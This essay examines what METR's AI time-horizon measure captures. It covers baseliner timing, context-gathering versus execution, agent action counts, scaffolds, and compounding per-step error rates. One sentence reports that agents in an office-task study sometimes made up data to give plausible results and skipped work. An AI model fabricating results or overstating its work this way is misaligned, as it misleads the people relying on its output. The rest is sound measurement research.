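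Leaving out failed attempts makes the recorded times too short, especially for long tasks, where baseliners often succeed on fewer than half of their attempts. Kwa and colleagues say they have less confidence in the ratings of long tasks for this reason. They still left the failures out, partly because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or insufficient expertise. In its study of other domains, METR corrected for failures where it could. For a set of computer-use tasks that people complete 72% of the time, it divided the human times by 0.72, which made them about 1.4 times as long. It did not apply this correction to its own suite.

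### Few tasks in the range that matters

*How to game the METR plot* also criticises the small number of tasks. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 tasks in the suite were that long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such skills because they could be misused. If so, the model's horizon was short mainly because of a gap in one skill, not because of the length of the tasks.

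METR largely accepts this criticism. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks are among the main reasons people overrate or misread the horizon. When METR tested its assumptions, the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of eight-hour machine learning tasks.

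METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 are eight hours or longer. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with the new suite. Measuring horizons at high success rates would require many more tasks. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimates that 99% horizons would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

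### Prediction without counting steps

Even a perfect correlation between human time and agent failure would not show that longer tasks have more steps, because the error rate per decision may rise with task length instead. Suppose every task in a suite has exactly 20 error-prone decisions, and long tasks take longer because each decision requires more thought. An agent that gets 1% of these decisions wrong on 40-minute tasks, 3.5% on 140-minute tasks and 6% on 240-minute tasks would have success rates of 82%, 49% and 29%. In a second suite, people make one such decision every two minutes, so longer tasks do have more of them. An agent that gets 1% of them wrong at every length would have almost the same success rates. Human time predicts failure equally well in both suites, but in the first it is unrelated to the number of steps.

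Task length predicts failure more strongly on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that this is because LiveCodeBench's hard problems are harder than its easy ones in ways other than being longer.

A correlation also does not show how an agent's success rate changes when someone alters a task so that it takes people longer. Kwa and colleagues altered a task in which the agent has to find a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer told the agent which report contained the answer. This raised the human time from 24 to 53 minutes. With a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 1, METR's curve predicts that o1's success rate would fall from 62% to 42%. Instead, it rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing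 because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly and found the right file more often. This is a single task with about a hundred runs, so it does not show how often a change that slows people down makes a task easier for an agent.

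## How much of the human time goes into learning the context?

METR times people who are new to a project, so part of their time goes into context-gathering, or finding out what an insider already knows. The rest goes into execution, or carrying out work whose method they already know. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer remembers similar bugs, can guess the cause, and knows which file to open and whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. An outsider has to work these things out before making the same change. The number of error-prone decisions per human minute (r) therefore depends on whether the person being timed is an insider or a newcomer.

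### One repair, timed twice

METR measured the difference on one of its own repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues, or written requests to fix or change something, that METR's staff had to resolve anyway and that no model had seen in training. They recorded how long the maintainers took and had outside baseliners attempt the same issues. They also ran three models from 2024 on each issue: GPT-4o, o1 and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so they split it, making six tasks in total.

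Most benchmarks only include tasks that a program can score, but Kwa and colleagues did not filter their issues this way. Maintainers graded every solution by hand, as they would review a colleague's proposed change. They gave 1 to a solution they could merge as it stood, 0.75 to one with trivial faults that they could still merge, 0.25 to one that needed minor changes first, and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite.

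In Issue 1, a step in a data pipeline crashed because it tried to save a plot to a location that did not exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a baseliner in 81, and both solutions got full marks. The table gives the times for all six tasks and each model's average grade over 5 to 12 attempts.

| Task | Maintainer | Baseliner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: crash when saving a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
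| Issue 8: change to the error-bar calculation | 20 min | 113 min (grade 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11: comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min (grade 0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the difference in minutes was fairly steady. Baseliners needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the repository than a general slowness. On the 235-minute task, a fixed 80 extra minutes would make an outsider take about a third longer than the maintainer, while a factor of 5 to 18 would mean 20 to 70 hours of work. METR has no baseliner time for that task, so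 neither prediction can be checked.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the agents' results were consistent with the baseliners' times but not with the maintainers'. METR's formula shows how large the difference is. The three models had horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes on METR's main suite. With these horizons and a slope of 1, the formula predicts the following average success rates on the four tasks that have both baseliner and maintainer times.

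| Model | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from baseliner times | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

A solution that nobody would merge can still get a grade of 0.25, so grades are not quite success rates. Even so, all three models did far worse than we would expect from the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a time horizon may match the work of a person with little context better than the work of an insider.

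Baseliner time matches agent performance less closely than the averages suggest. Each of the four tasks took a baseliner 69 to 113 minutes, but o1 almost always solved two of them and never solved the other two. People and models also had trouble for different reasons. Baseliners asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program that tracks data files and reruns the steps of an analysis) and needed reminders of what bootstrapping is (a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data). The models had this knowledge of tools and techniques, but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Baseliner time may therefore match the agents' average partly by luck.

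### Comments in ten files

The models did worse on issue 11 than either the maintainer's or the baseliner's time would predict. The issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files, and the maintainers found it the easiest issue. None of the models' 31 attempts produced a solution that a maintainer would merge. The maintainer's time of 5 minutes would imply success rates of 65 to 89%, depending on the model, and even the baseliner's 93 minutes would imply about six successes in the 31 attempts.

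A single misunderstanding that spoils the whole set of comments is a more plausible explanation for so many failures than simple carelessness. If each file had an independent one-in-five chance of an error, the models would still have completed about one attempt in nine, and the chance of 31 failures in a row would be about 3%. The maintainers already knew what the comments should contain, so they were not at risk of this misunderstanding.

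The range of 5 to 18 comes from a small experiment with one codebase, four baseliner times and only models from 2024. METR would not normally count the attempt with a grade of 0.25 as a success. Context also affected the grading. Contractors who graded the solutions for METR were much less consistent (correlations of 50 to 60%) than the maintainers (88 to 91%), and they took 8 minutes per solution, while maintainers took 3.5. Part of what makes a solution good was therefore hard for someone outside the project to see.

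### Later tests with newer models

METR's later *Research Update* (2025) tested newer models against maintainers' standards but did not time outsiders against insiders again. Agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Reviewers read 15 of its solutions and found none fit to merge as it stood. The code often worked but had faults in formatting, test coverage or general quality.

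METR (2026) found a similar gap with agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

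Some of these rejections probably happened because the agents lacked context. A project's rules about tests and style are often unwritten, and a reviewer can explain one to a newcomer in a sentence. METR does not call the result a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. But bad code can also come from a lack of skill, so missing context probably explains less than half of the rejections.

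### What baseliners do with their time

METR designs its tasks to need little context, but people still spend much of their time learning or recalling information. Kwa and colleagues watched screen recordings of 50 baseline attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). METR doesn't count this information as context, because outside experts may know it, but recalling it also adds time.

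A 10-minute task may therefore contain anything from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of work on the problem itself, so two tasks of equal length could differ threefold in execution time. This may be one reason why Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. A fixed overhead would instead make difficulty rise faster than expected from the total time. If every task began with five minutes of reading, going from 10 minutes to 20 would triple the execution time, from 5 minutes to 15.

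SWE-bench Verified shows how much completion time can depend on who is assumed to do the task. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the codebase, and sorted the issues into four time ranges. METR converted the shortest range, under 15 minutes, into a single estimate of 3.9 minutes. Its baseliners then attempted four issues from that range and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. For two issues in the range of one to four hours, the estimate was 120 minutes and the measured average was 131.6.

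The baseliners were more than eight times slower than the estimate on the short issues and only 10% slower on the long ones. This again suggests a startup time that matters less as tasks get longer, although METR timed only six issues and the annotators may have guessed badly. The choice of worker also changes how fast AI appears to improve, because the annotators' estimates give the weaker models very short horizons. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's suite, while o1 has 51 and 39 minutes respectively. With the annotators' estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

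Skill also affects completion time. Rein told AXRP that a short script to process a table of 50 or 100 rows takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, and the best engineers would be faster still. In its note on the limits of the measure, METR estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. The maintainer experiment suggests that context can have a much larger effect on tasks outside the suite.

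### The jump after the one-step tasks

METR deliberately leaves the time spent learning context out of the human times for its shortest tasks, the software atomic actions. Its web application starts the clock after the general instructions, so the recorded time covers only reading the question and choosing an answer. A ten-minute time on a longer task, however, may include five minutes of reading and remembering. METR's curve plots both kinds of time on the same axis.

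Success rates drop abruptly between the one-step tasks and the tasks in HCAST, the set that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. GPT-4o got 98% of the one-step tasks right but only 30% of the HCAST tasks. A version of GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, got 95% and 1%. Some of the drop is expected because the HCAST tasks are longer. Most one-step tasks take seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, with few tasks in between. But Kwa and colleagues also describe a jump in the success rates that their curve does not capture.

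The difference in timing cannot cause the drop in success rate by itself. Subtracting the reading time from the longer tasks would move them closer to the one-step tasks on the time axis without changing their success rates, so the drop would look steeper. The more likely cause is the work that the timing leaves out. A one-step question contains everything the model needs, while in a longer task an agent has to find the relevant files, operate the tools and submit its answer in the right form. GPT-3.5 could make the individual choices but almost never completed a whole task.

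The position of the one-step tasks affects the slope of the success curve. METR (2026) reports that its formula is very sensitive to how well models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the fitted slope too shallow. Someone who uses the slope as evidence about the number of steps is therefore relying partly on tasks that METR timed differently.

### What context minutes do to the count of decisions

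Suppose a baseliner spends c minutes on gathering context and e minutes on execution, so that t = c + e. If the agent already has the knowledge that the baseliner had to acquire, only the execution contains error-prone decisions. With q such decisions per minute of execution, the number per human minute is

r = N/t = q·e/(c + e)

In Issue 1, e was about 5 minutes and c about 76, so r would be a sixteenth of q. This assumes the execution is not mostly repetitive typing, which would also lower q.

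Suppose a baseliner needs 100 minutes for a task and spends 80 of them learning an unfamiliar tool. The other 20 minutes contain 10 error-prone decisions, one every two minutes, and the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If the agent already knows the tool, it succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Someone who assumed one decision every two minutes for the whole task would count 50 decisions and predict 0.99^50, or about 61%. From the actual 90% success rate, they would infer an error rate of 0.2% per decision, a fifth of the true rate.

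The same assumptions affect comparisons between tasks. Suppose a second task with the same tool has 100 minutes of execution and takes the baseliner 180 minutes in total. That is less than twice as long as the first task, but the second task has 50 decisions instead of 10, so the agent's success rate falls to 61%. If decisions had grown in proportion to total time, there would be 18 and the success rate would be 83%.

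The agent may also lack this knowledge. In another 100-minute task with the same 10 routine decisions, the baseliner might spend the 80 minutes reading old code to work out an unwritten convention. The whole task depends on one further choice that follows from this convention. A maintainer makes that choice in seconds, but an agent that guesses it correctly one time in 20 succeeds with probability 0.99^10 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. If we spread this failure evenly over the 11 decisions, the agent appears to get about a quarter of them wrong, although it makes ten of them with 99% reliability.

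Both 100-minute tasks would take an insider about 20 minutes and a baseliner 100, yet the agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at one and 4.5% at the other. Neither human time predicts this difference, which comes from what the agent knows. Baseliner time is more useful than insider time in one way, because a long baseliner time on a simple change suggests that the task depends on something the description leaves out.

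METR's suite probably contains few unwritten decisions, since its designers write the instructions so that an outsider can succeed. Epoch AI similarly says that METR's tasks tend to be closed-ended and self-contained, while real tasks come bundled together and are hard to separate. Rein said that much of the challenge in the real world is finding out what to do. One of his colleagues would call hardly any of METR's tasks messy, because the instructions and automatic scoring settle what to do in advance.

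Even when the context is written down, an agent can make errors if it doesn't look for it. In one METR task, the instructions point to a local document that describes a programming interface. Even agents that succeeded usually began by guessing how the interface worked, and read the document only after an error message. The time a person spends reading the document corresponds to a single choice for the agent, whether to read or to guess. A wrong guess does little harm if an error message reveals it, but could make the whole task fail if the code runs without an error.

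If agents fail because they lack information, supplying it should help. In a comment on METR's paper, Albanie predicted a sharp rise in time horizons for two reasons. He expected longer tasks to depend more on context, and he expected developers to soon give models information that they were leaving out, which he called a "context overhang". He later marked the prediction as fulfilled, citing METR's results for o3. But METR's tasks need little context, so a longer horizon on them is weak evidence for his explanation.

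*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the idea more directly by giving Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex written notes about a project always, selectively or not at all. The tasks came from real repositories. On one issue from pdm, a Python package manager, Claude succeeded in one of three attempts without the notes, two of three when it always had them, and one of three when it had them selectively. Codex failed all nine attempts. On another pdm issue, Claude succeeded every time, while Codex's results varied with the notes, from one success in three attempts to three. With three attempts per condition, a difference of one success may be chance.

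The evidence for a pattern across tasks is somewhat stronger. The two agents mostly found the same tasks hard (a rank correlation of 0.75 over 15 tasks), but 6 of the 15 were borderline for only one of them, meaning that it sometimes solved the task and sometimes failed. Notes about the project can visibly change the results only on borderline tasks. So whether missing context adds an error-prone decision depends on the agent as well as the task, and human time cannot capture this because it is the same for every agent.

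## Do agents take the same steps as people, and how fast?

A task's human completion time doesn't depend on which agent attempts it, but the number of actions does, and agents often work differently from people. METR says that agents are faster than people on the tasks they complete largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a whole program at once, while a person writes and tests it piece by piece, and the agent has less to look up. Many agents also write code much faster than engineers.

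None of this shows that agents face fewer error-prone decisions (N). A program written in one action contains the same choices as one that a person builds up over 40 edits. Agents save time on lookups because they already have the knowledge. One agent, for example, already knew the tool that its baseliner spent 80 minutes learning. Faster typing reduces the time per decision but not the number of decisions.

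METR publishes no exact running times, and its statement about speed covers only successful runs. According to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), a 2025 study called SWE-Effi found that coding agents used four times as many resources on failed attempts as on successful ones. If failed runs were included, agents would probably look slower than METR's statement suggests.

In September 2025, Rein estimated that agents take 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks. If such a task takes a person two hours, the agent takes one action for every 2.4 to 12 minutes of human work. Filan compared the 8-million-token limit to about six Bibles of text, and Rein told AXRP that a run within this limit still cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert.

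Some figures from 2026 are much higher. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the first runs on SWE-Marathon, a test of long tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so the agent took roughly three actions for each minute a person would need, about eight times as many as the top of Rein's range implies. Desktop tasks don't necessarily contain eight times as many decisions, because METR's agents type commands, and one command can run a whole script, while agents in OSWorld 2.0 also click through menus and forms.

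### The same tasks, done by people and agents

The largest gap in action counts comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 professionals to do 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents. People took 981 actions on average and agents took 34.

Much of this gap depends on what counts as an action. The raw recordings of people's work contained 5,831 actions on average, because they listed every key press and scroll separately. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, along with quick double clicks, reduced the count to 981. Even after merging, an agent might type an entire file in one action, while a person might type only a short phrase.

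The agents finished at least 88% faster than the average person. If that figure means time saved, they took about a ninth as long with 29 times fewer actions, so each agent action took roughly three times as long as a human one. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design tasks that people did by eye. They also produced worse work and sometimes made up data to give a plausible result, so part of their speed may come from skipping work.

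By contrast, agents that operate a computer through its screen can take more steps than a task needs and more time than a person would. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out by hand the fewest steps needed for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. The best agents took about 2.7 to 4.3 times as many. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers think a person with basic computer skills could do in under 30 seconds. Most of the time went to calls to the language model for planning and checking. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model the whole run's history at every step.

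The minimum step counts in this study are ideal paths worked out by annotators. Real people would sometimes click in the wrong place, so agents probably exceed real people's step counts by less than the study reports. The agents tested are also old. The best completed 41.4% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a standardised speed test for such agents, still cites OSWorld-Human for the finding that agents take longer than people.

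### Do longer tasks take more steps?

The time people take on a task is only loosely related to the number of steps, even when the same people supply both numbers. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) recorded the steps and seconds people took on tasks for several operating systems. Android tasks needed the fewest steps, 46 on average, but took 207 seconds, while macOS tasks needed the most, 89, and were the quickest at 165 seconds. People therefore took about 13 steps per minute on Android and 32 on macOS. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to factors such as slow feedback, app start-up time, and the need to check that the result was saved.

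The agents did much worse on macOS than on Android, though people took less time on the macOS tasks. People also took more steps on macOS. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81% of the Android tasks and 54% of the macOS tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon showed similar gaps. This might suggest that the number of steps predicts failure better than completion time does, but the platforms differ in many other ways. All three models did worst on iOS, where tasks took people about as long as on Android.

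In OSWorld 2.0, tasks that take people longer also take agents more steps on average. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, and on none of those that take more than two hours. Between the same two groups, the share of tasks averaging 301 to 450 steps rose from 19% to 43%. Each run was limited to 500 steps, so it is unclear how far the averages would otherwise rise on the longest tasks. Agents' success followed human time less closely than their step counts did. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard for them.

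Researchers have much more data on coding agents because many of them publish their runs on SWE-bench Verified, whose issues come with estimated human times. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of the 500 issues four times. The rank correlation between estimated human time and tokens used was 0.32 (0 means no connection, and 1 means that longer tasks always use more tokens). About 7% of the issues estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue estimated at over an hour, and about 11% of the issues estimated at over an hour used fewer than the average issue estimated at under 15 minutes.

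*SHERLOC* (2026) found similarly weak correlations, between 0.2 and 0.3, for the numbers of turns and tokens that a single model used. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) sorted the public runs of six models by the same time ranges and found that agents read, analysed, tested and edited more on longer issues. The agents' success was more closely related to the number of reading and analysis calls they made than to the number of lines they edited.

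These correlations probably understate the true relationship. According to *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), 91% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified were estimated to take under an hour, and only 0.6% over four hours. A narrow range lowers correlations, as it does in METR's data. The time estimates are also rough, as METR's timings of a few issues showed.

None of these datasets can settle how human time relates to the number of steps. A proper test would time people and run several agents on the same tasks, ranging from a few minutes to many hours, and count human and agent actions in the same way. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they used only 16 tasks. Even a proper test would count actions rather than error-prone decisions.

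### Reliability per action

Suppose a person does a two-hour task in 400 actions and an agent does it in 30, and every action has the same chance of ruining the task. For a 50% chance of success, the person needs a reliability per action of

0.5^(1/400) ≈ 99.83%

and the agent needs

0.5^(1/30) ≈ 97.7%

To succeed half the time, the person can make at most about one fatal error per 580 actions, and the agent one per 44. Combining the reliability of one with the action count of the other gives badly wrong success rates. At the agent's 97.7% reliability per action, the person's 400 actions would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. At the person's 99.83%, the agent's 30 actions would succeed 95% of the time.

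Neither figure gives the error rate per decision (ε). If the task has ten error-prone decisions, both the person and the agent must get each one right 93.3% of the time to have a 50% chance of completing the task, however many actions they take.

The agent's count of 30 also depends partly on its scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, so two models in its data may work through different software. OSWorld 2.0 shows how much the scaffold can matter. It ran two Claude models with one tool call per turn, and again with a tool that let them make several calls in a turn. The last two columns of the table give the constant error rate that would produce the observed share of completed tasks if every task had the average number of tool calls or turns.

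| Model and setting | Tool calls per task | Turns per task | Tasks completed | Implied error rate per tool call | Implied error rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one call per turn | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| Opus 4.8, several calls per turn | 481.8 | 103 | 20.6% | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| Opus 4.7, one call per turn | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| Opus 4.7, several calls per turn | 597.1 | 160.7 | 18.2% | 0.28% | 1.1% |

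With several calls per turn, Opus 4.8 completed about the same share of tasks, but it made two and a half times as many tool calls in about half as many turns. It therefore seems to make far fewer errors per tool call and far more per turn. These error rates mean little in themselves, because real tasks differ in length and difficulty, but they show that reliability per action is only meaningful together with the scaffold that defines an action.

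Models also have their own ways of working. On issues that all eight models solved, Bai and colleagues found that the models with high token use viewed and changed files more often, and that about half of these actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that five models' token use on the same problems varied substantially across four programming languages, partly because models kept submitting code that did not compile in languages they were worse at. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that the cost of adding the same feature to a program with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds.

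Human completion time doesn't change when an engineer swaps the agent's scaffold, so it is a more neutral measure for comparing models than the number of actions an agent takes. It is still not a count of steps.

### When speed matters

In the compounding formula, success depends only on N and ε, not on running time. A faster agent makes the same decisions sooner, with the same chance of getting each one right. The hazard rate is measured per minute of human completion time, not per minute of the agent's running time. If an agent with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task finishes its runs in 12 minutes, its hazard rate is 0.58% per human minute but 5.8% per minute of running time. Doubling the hardware speed would double the second figure without causing more errors.

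Speed does affect success when a run has a limit. METR limits both time and tokens, and an agent that reaches either limit before finishing fails, even if every decision it made was right. Long runs are especially likely to hit token limits, because agents like those in Bai and colleagues' study resend the entire history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 100 turns process about 10 million tokens, but 200 turns process about 40 million. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens, since a tight limit would make long tasks look harder than they are. But a larger budget does not always help. In OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

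Slowness can also raise an agent's error rate per decision. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up advertisement moves around a travel-booking page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Waiting for programs limits how much faster an agent can be. Suppose a two-hour task includes an hour of waiting for a machine learning model to train. An agent that is ten times faster at everything else still needs 66 minutes, so it is less than twice as fast as the person. If the baseliner only waits during that hour, the wait adds time but no decisions, so the task has half as many decisions per human minute (r) as it would without the wait. Waiting can also inflate action counts, and it made up 13.9% of the agents' actions in OSWorld 2.0.

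A fast agent can also use the time it saves to try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, though the agent or its user must be able to tell which attempt worked. But attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it solves the remaining tasks half the time, three attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above about 67%.

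Spending more on a single attempt does not reliably improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on the same issue by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents were much more likely to reopen and re-edit files.

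## Which steps put the whole task at risk?

An agent that solves 99% of one-hour mathematics problems will almost certainly get some wrong in a set of a thousand, but few people would call the whole attempt a failure, because 990 correct answers are worth nearly as much as 1,000. METR's rule for what counts as a single task excludes such sets. It also excludes searching ten million words of text for a few specific details. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours to read it all, but the search can fail only at one of those details or at something that resembles one.

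METR's rule therefore removes the tasks for which human time would be most misleading. It excludes only work that people can "trivially" split into independent pieces, so it is unclear whether it covers long, repetitive work inside a single project. Suppose a programmer has to update 300 files to a new convention, at three minutes each. The job takes 15 hours, and 300 people could each take one file. But a programmer who misunderstood the convention would get all 300 files wrong, much as one misreading probably spoiled the comments in METR's ten-file issue. Going from 10 files to 300 multiplies the human time by 30 but adds few new ways to fail the whole task.

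The rule is based on whether people can divide the work, while the number of error-prone decisions (N) depends on whether one mistake ruins the result. A task can also be easy to divide even though one mistake would ruin it. For example, ten lawyers can split up a thousand-page contract, but missing a single clause may ruin the deal.

### Counting the steps exactly

Human completion time doesn't tell us how many steps a task has, so some researchers have built artificial tasks with a known number of steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the list of words is the plan, so the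 researchers can lengthen the task without making any step harder.

The first test covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1%, that would have happened at turn 69. Reaching 50% at turn 15 takes an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn, so near-perfect accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to accuracy on later ones.

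Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but did worse the more errors it contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text will tend to follow a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

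Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that do not reason.

In another test, the researchers gave each model the whole list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The table converts the results into a constant error rate per step, and into human time, assuming a person needs ten seconds to look up a number and add it.

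| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Human time at 10 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% | 6 hours |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% | 72 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% | 64 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | 20 minutes |

On METR's tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If its 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of that, as for the models in the 2025 paper, it was 23 to 34 minutes. GPT-5 could then do at least ten times as many minutes of adding as of METR's software work with the same reliability. The adding task has six steps per minute of human work, probably more than most programming, but each step is far less likely to go wrong.

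The test is artificial, which limits this comparison. The models had no calculator, and several people could split the list and combine their totals, so METR might not count it as a long task. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake.

### A million moves without an error

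In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves, or 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Earlier experiments found that leading models could usually write out the solution for up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

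In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to complete the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. They split the puzzle into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each one. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong by then.

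The model's error rate on a single move was around one in a thousand, and it did not rise noticeably when the researchers added disks. This differs from the growing error rate in Sinha and colleagues' first experiment, probably because each call started without any history. The effect of voting follows from a formula for games in which the first player to get k points ahead wins. If the model gets a step wrong with probability ε, and always gives the same wrong answer when it does, the chance of completing s steps is

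S = (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k)^(−s)

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move per step | Chance of a perfect 20-disk run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate a lead of four votes would be enough for a billion moves. The number of steps hardly limits an agent that can check each step with little effort.

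Voting works less well when errors repeat. In a trial of 10,000 moves, each run twice independently, the model got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially before the system discarded badly formatted answers. A few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the model has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and there is only one rival answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the correct one only 23% of the time. The method therefore suits steps that the model can nearly always do, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps in advance. They distinguish executing a given strategy from insight, and say that steps requiring insight may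 carry uncertainty that no amount of voting removes.

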